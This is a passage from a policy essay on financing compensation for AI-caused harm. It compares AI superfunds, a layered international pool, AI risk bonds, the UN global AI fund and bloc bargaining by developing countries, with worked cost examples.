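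An AI superfund would have a clear advantage over the climate laws if it passed before most of the damage occurred, because the state could tell developers in advance what they would owe. Developers could then take more care or set money aside. By contrast, Frazier expects oil companies to argue that Vermont is punishing them for conduct that was legal at the time. He advised lawmakers to watch how Vermont's law fared before writing their own, and the main development since then has been litigation.

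### A pool for cross-border harm

No American state has a reason to send its AI superfund's money to Australia or Malawi, so victims abroad need an international scheme. Tran looks for models in vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and cross-border pollution, comparing them by how complicated the risk is and how quickly somebody has to respond. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong information that costs her money, it is easy to see who lost what, and large insurers are already testing policies for such errors. A financial crash is complicated and needs a response within days. Slow environmental damage is also complicated, but governments can delay their response and hope that others will act. AI could cause all of these kinds of harm, so a single scheme is unlikely to suit them all.

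During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing program Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up a scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove that a manufacturer had been careless. The scheme covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts, who could hardly have sued a foreign drug company. Manufacturers also benefited because they could deliver vaccines quickly without first assessing their legal risks in every country.

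Tran finds wide support among scholars for compensating AI victims without proof of fault, since it is often hard to establish who was careless and whether their carelessness caused the harm. Using public money is more controversial because private companies develop AI mostly for profit, whereas nearly everyone benefits when vaccines stop a pandemic. Tran thinks the case for public money is stronger when a government is deeply involved, for instance because it deployed the system or developed it with a company.

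American nuclear liability law offers a way to combine private and public money. In the 1950s companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could cost more than they owned, and insurers would not cover all of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each operator to buy $50–65 million of private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed compensation above that. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government guarantee with a pool funded by operators. If the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds its insurance, the operators of all the others must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor.

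Tran suggests considering a similarly layered model for AI. Private insurers would pay first, national funds would cover the next part, and governments acting together would guarantee the rest. For example, if an AI agent did $5 billion of damage in several countries, the developer's insurer might pay $500 million, a pool financed by all developers $3 billion, and governments the remaining $1.5 billion. Victims would apply to one office, which would pay them and then argue with the insurers and developers. They could be paid even if nobody found out whose model had done the damage, as long as it was clear that AI had.

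That arrangement would matter most in poor countries. Tran warns that private insurance alone would leave victims unprotected where insurance markets are undeveloped or the state is too weak to support them.

Tran expects rivalry between states to stand in the way of such a scheme. Governments increasingly behave as if they were in an AI arms race and want to keep control of a technology they consider strategic, so they will not readily add to the costs of the companies they are relying on to win. Tran therefore describes principles that a scheme could borrow and deliberately proposes no particular institution. The outlook is somewhat better for sudden disasters. A near-miss with AI in nuclear command systems, or an attack on critical infrastructure, could frighten governments into cooperating briefly, as financial crises have done, whereas gradual harm to jobs or public knowledge would not.

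### AI risk bonds

Another proposal would raise the money from investors before any harm occurs. It copies catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to share the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer would sell a bond, and the investors' money would go into escrow, where the developer could not use it. The bond's terms would describe a bad outcome, such as an AI system deceiving users in a way that caused losses above a stated amount. If that happened before the bond expired, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back with interest.

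Victims would not depend on the developer still being in business, which solves part of the problem of disasters that bankrupt the company responsible. The interest rate is supposed to encourage safety. If investors care only about their average return, the rate they require for a one-year bond is:

*Interest rate = (1 + safe rate) ÷ (1 − chance of losing the money) − 1*

If the safe rate is 4% and investors have a 2% chance of losing everything, the bond must pay about 6.1% interest to match the safe return on average. With a 5% chance, it must pay about 9.5%. On a $500 million bond, after subtracting the 4% that the money earns in escrow, the safer developer pays about $11 million a year for its cover and the more dangerous one about $27 million. Real investors dislike risk and would ask for more, but the safer developer would still pay less. Independent auditors would rate each developer,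 since few investors could judge an AI system for themselves.

The weak point is the trigger, which each developer would write for itself because nobody can list in advance everything an AI system might do wrong. Investors would certainly dislike a vague trigger, but a narrow one makes them less likely to lose their money. Supporters of the idea nonetheless expect investors to demand more interest in both cases. In the example, a developer could reduce the chance of a payout from 5% to 2% either by making its system safer or by excluding most kinds of harm from the bond, and it would save about $16 million either way. A regulator would have to set a minimum trigger on behalf of the victims, who are not party to the sale.

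Jamaica had a $150 million catastrophe bond with such a trigger, based on the air pressure at the center of a storm. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in 2024, but its pressure was not low enough for the bond to pay anything. Hurricane Melissa met the condition in 2025, and within weeks Jamaica became entitled to the whole sum, which covered only about 1% of the storm's cost. Outsiders can measure a storm's air pressure, but much of the evidence about an AI incident would be in the logs of the developer that had sold the bond.

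### The UN's global AI fund

A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. Governments responded that month by asking the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund was still a proposal at that point, with no formula for who should contribute.

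Despite its similar name, the AI fund has a different purpose from the loss-and-damage Fund. If an AI agent shut down a hospital in Malawi, the AI fund might already have trained some of the engineers who repaired the hospital's computers, but it would not pay for the canceled operations. As a rich country, Australia could not use the AI fund to recover the cost of the Medicare breach either.

A fund for access is simpler to run than one for compensation because nobody has to establish who harmed whom. It could also make people safer if hospitals and agencies learned to protect their systems. But developers and host states could cite their contributions when asked for compensation, even though giving aid doesn't remove any duty to pay for harm.

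### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Payer | Trigger | Recipient | Basis | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate superfund laws | large fossil fuel producers | past emissions over a billion tons | the state, for local projects | contribution | state law; New York's is blocked |
| AI superfund | AI developers and large companies adopting AI | public costs of AI harm | the state, for recovery and retraining | contribution, with some fault | would need a state law |
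| Cross-border pool | insurers and developers, then governments | AI harm across borders | victims | contribution, without fault | would need a treaty |
| AI risk bonds | investors, whom the developer pays | an event defined in the bond | victims of that event | contract | voluntary unless regulators require them |
| UN global AI fund | governments and other donors | none | developing countries | need | voluntary |

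The loss-and-damage Fund involves no admission of liability, relies on voluntary contributions, pays slowly and takes no account of how donors behave. The proposed AI schemes would improve on it in different ways.

Only the superfund laws make companies legally liable. An oil company billed by New York would owe the money but would not have to apologize or admit wrongdoing. A pool or a bond could pay victims without settling who was liable. That would be acceptable for most victims, provided they could still sue for losses the scheme did not cover. If developers wanted protection from lawsuits in return for contributing, victims would need to be sure the payments were large enough to justify giving up their right to sue.

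The most important difference between these schemes is whether payment is compulsory. A state legislature can require companies to pay, and a treaty could do the same internationally. Risk bonds would attract the developers that expected to pay the least interest, so the most dangerous companies would be the least likely to issue them. The Windfall Clause has the same problem because it binds only companies that sign it. The UN's AI fund would repeat the loss-and-damage Fund's main weakness by letting contributors choose what to give.

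A bond could pay within weeks because the money would already be in escrow. Payment under Superfund laws is much slower, and a pool would fall somewhere in between. It could advance a hospital money for new computers and settle the rest of the claim later. The loss-and-damage Fund has so far been unable to pay Nepal in this way.

Of these schemes, the climate superfund laws give companies the least reason to take care, since companies cannot undo emissions from 2005. An AI superfund could reward careful developers if states found a way to measure care. A pool to which all developers contributed equally might do the opposite, because the careful ones would pay for the careless ones' accidents. Contributions should therefore rise after an incident and fall after good test results. Bonds would affect a developer's conduct mainly before they are sold. After the sale, investors bear the loss up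 to the value of the bond, and the developer's only financial reason to avoid that loss is that its next bond would cost more. Making the developer pay the first part of any loss would help, as would the punitive damages discussed in the last section.

### Bargaining as a bloc

Poor countries cannot pass a superfund law for California, but Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan argue in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) that they have more power than most writing on AI governance assumes. They think that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of southern states, could have real influence over rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. They argue that some of these countries matter to developers because of how companies build and use advanced models, and that southern coalitions have shaped international rules before, including in the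 climate talks.

The climate precedent supports collective action up to a point. By acting together, small island states and their allies won a fund and a favorable legal opinion, but not much money. Southern governments also sometimes disagreed with each other, and they might disagree about AI too, since India wants to build a large AI industry and may not want strict liability for it.

A bloc of countries has more leverage over AI developers than it had over carbon emitters, because developers want its customers. Vanuatu could not stop carbon dioxide from an American power plant at its border, but a bloc could require AI companies to join a compensation pool before selling to its governments, banks and hospitals. The oil-spill conventions already require a large tanker to have proof of insurance to enter a member's port, even if the country whose flag it flies has not joined.

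Suppose a developer has sales of $40 billion a year, 5% of them in the bloc, and membership of the pool costs $200 million a year. Leaving the bloc would cost it $2 billion a year in sales. Even if only half of that were profit, paying would cost less than leaving. A small country acting alone could not make the same demand, because a developer might withdraw.

Such a rule would miss developers that publish their models for free, because they have no sales to lose. It would also annoy the governments of the countries where developers are based. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries that depend more than Canada on American aid or trade would find it hard to resist such pressure, so they have reason to act together and to include a few large markets.

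### Why would host states agree?

High-emitting countries refused to accept strict liability or a contribution formula for climate damage. The United States and China have much the same reasons to refuse both for AI, and their rivalry gives them another.

Agreeing before the damage occurs may not be easier, even though no one has a large bill to pay yet. Industrialized countries rejected the insurance pool proposed in 1991 even though any claims were years away. Host states that expect to remain leaders in AI already know fairly well that they would be paying compensation rather than receiving it.

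The United States and China have one reason to join a compensation pool that high emitters lacked. A Chinese agent could shut down an American hospital as easily as an American agent could break into a Chinese ministry, so each country would gain a source of compensation for its own victims. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position when they accepted strict liability for falling satellites. A pool that charged American and Chinese developers at the same rate would also put neither at a disadvantage. But each government would have to trust the other's companies to report their accidents, and OpenAI has already been slow to tell a friendly government about one.

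Developers might ask for a scheme if it limited what they could owe. Nuclear companies wanted such a limit before they would build reactors, and vaccine makers wanted protection from lawsuits around the world. AI companies have gone ahead without protection, so they currently have less reason to give anything in return for it. That could change if a court awarded very large damages against one of them, or if insurers stopped covering AI accidents.

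Host states are therefore most likely to accept a pool that has a fixed cap, requires no finding of fault, and applies the same terms to their rivals. A pool capped at a few billion dollars could pay for break-ins, thefts and hospital failures. Victims of a larger disaster would bear most of the cost unless governments agreed to guarantee the amount above the cap.
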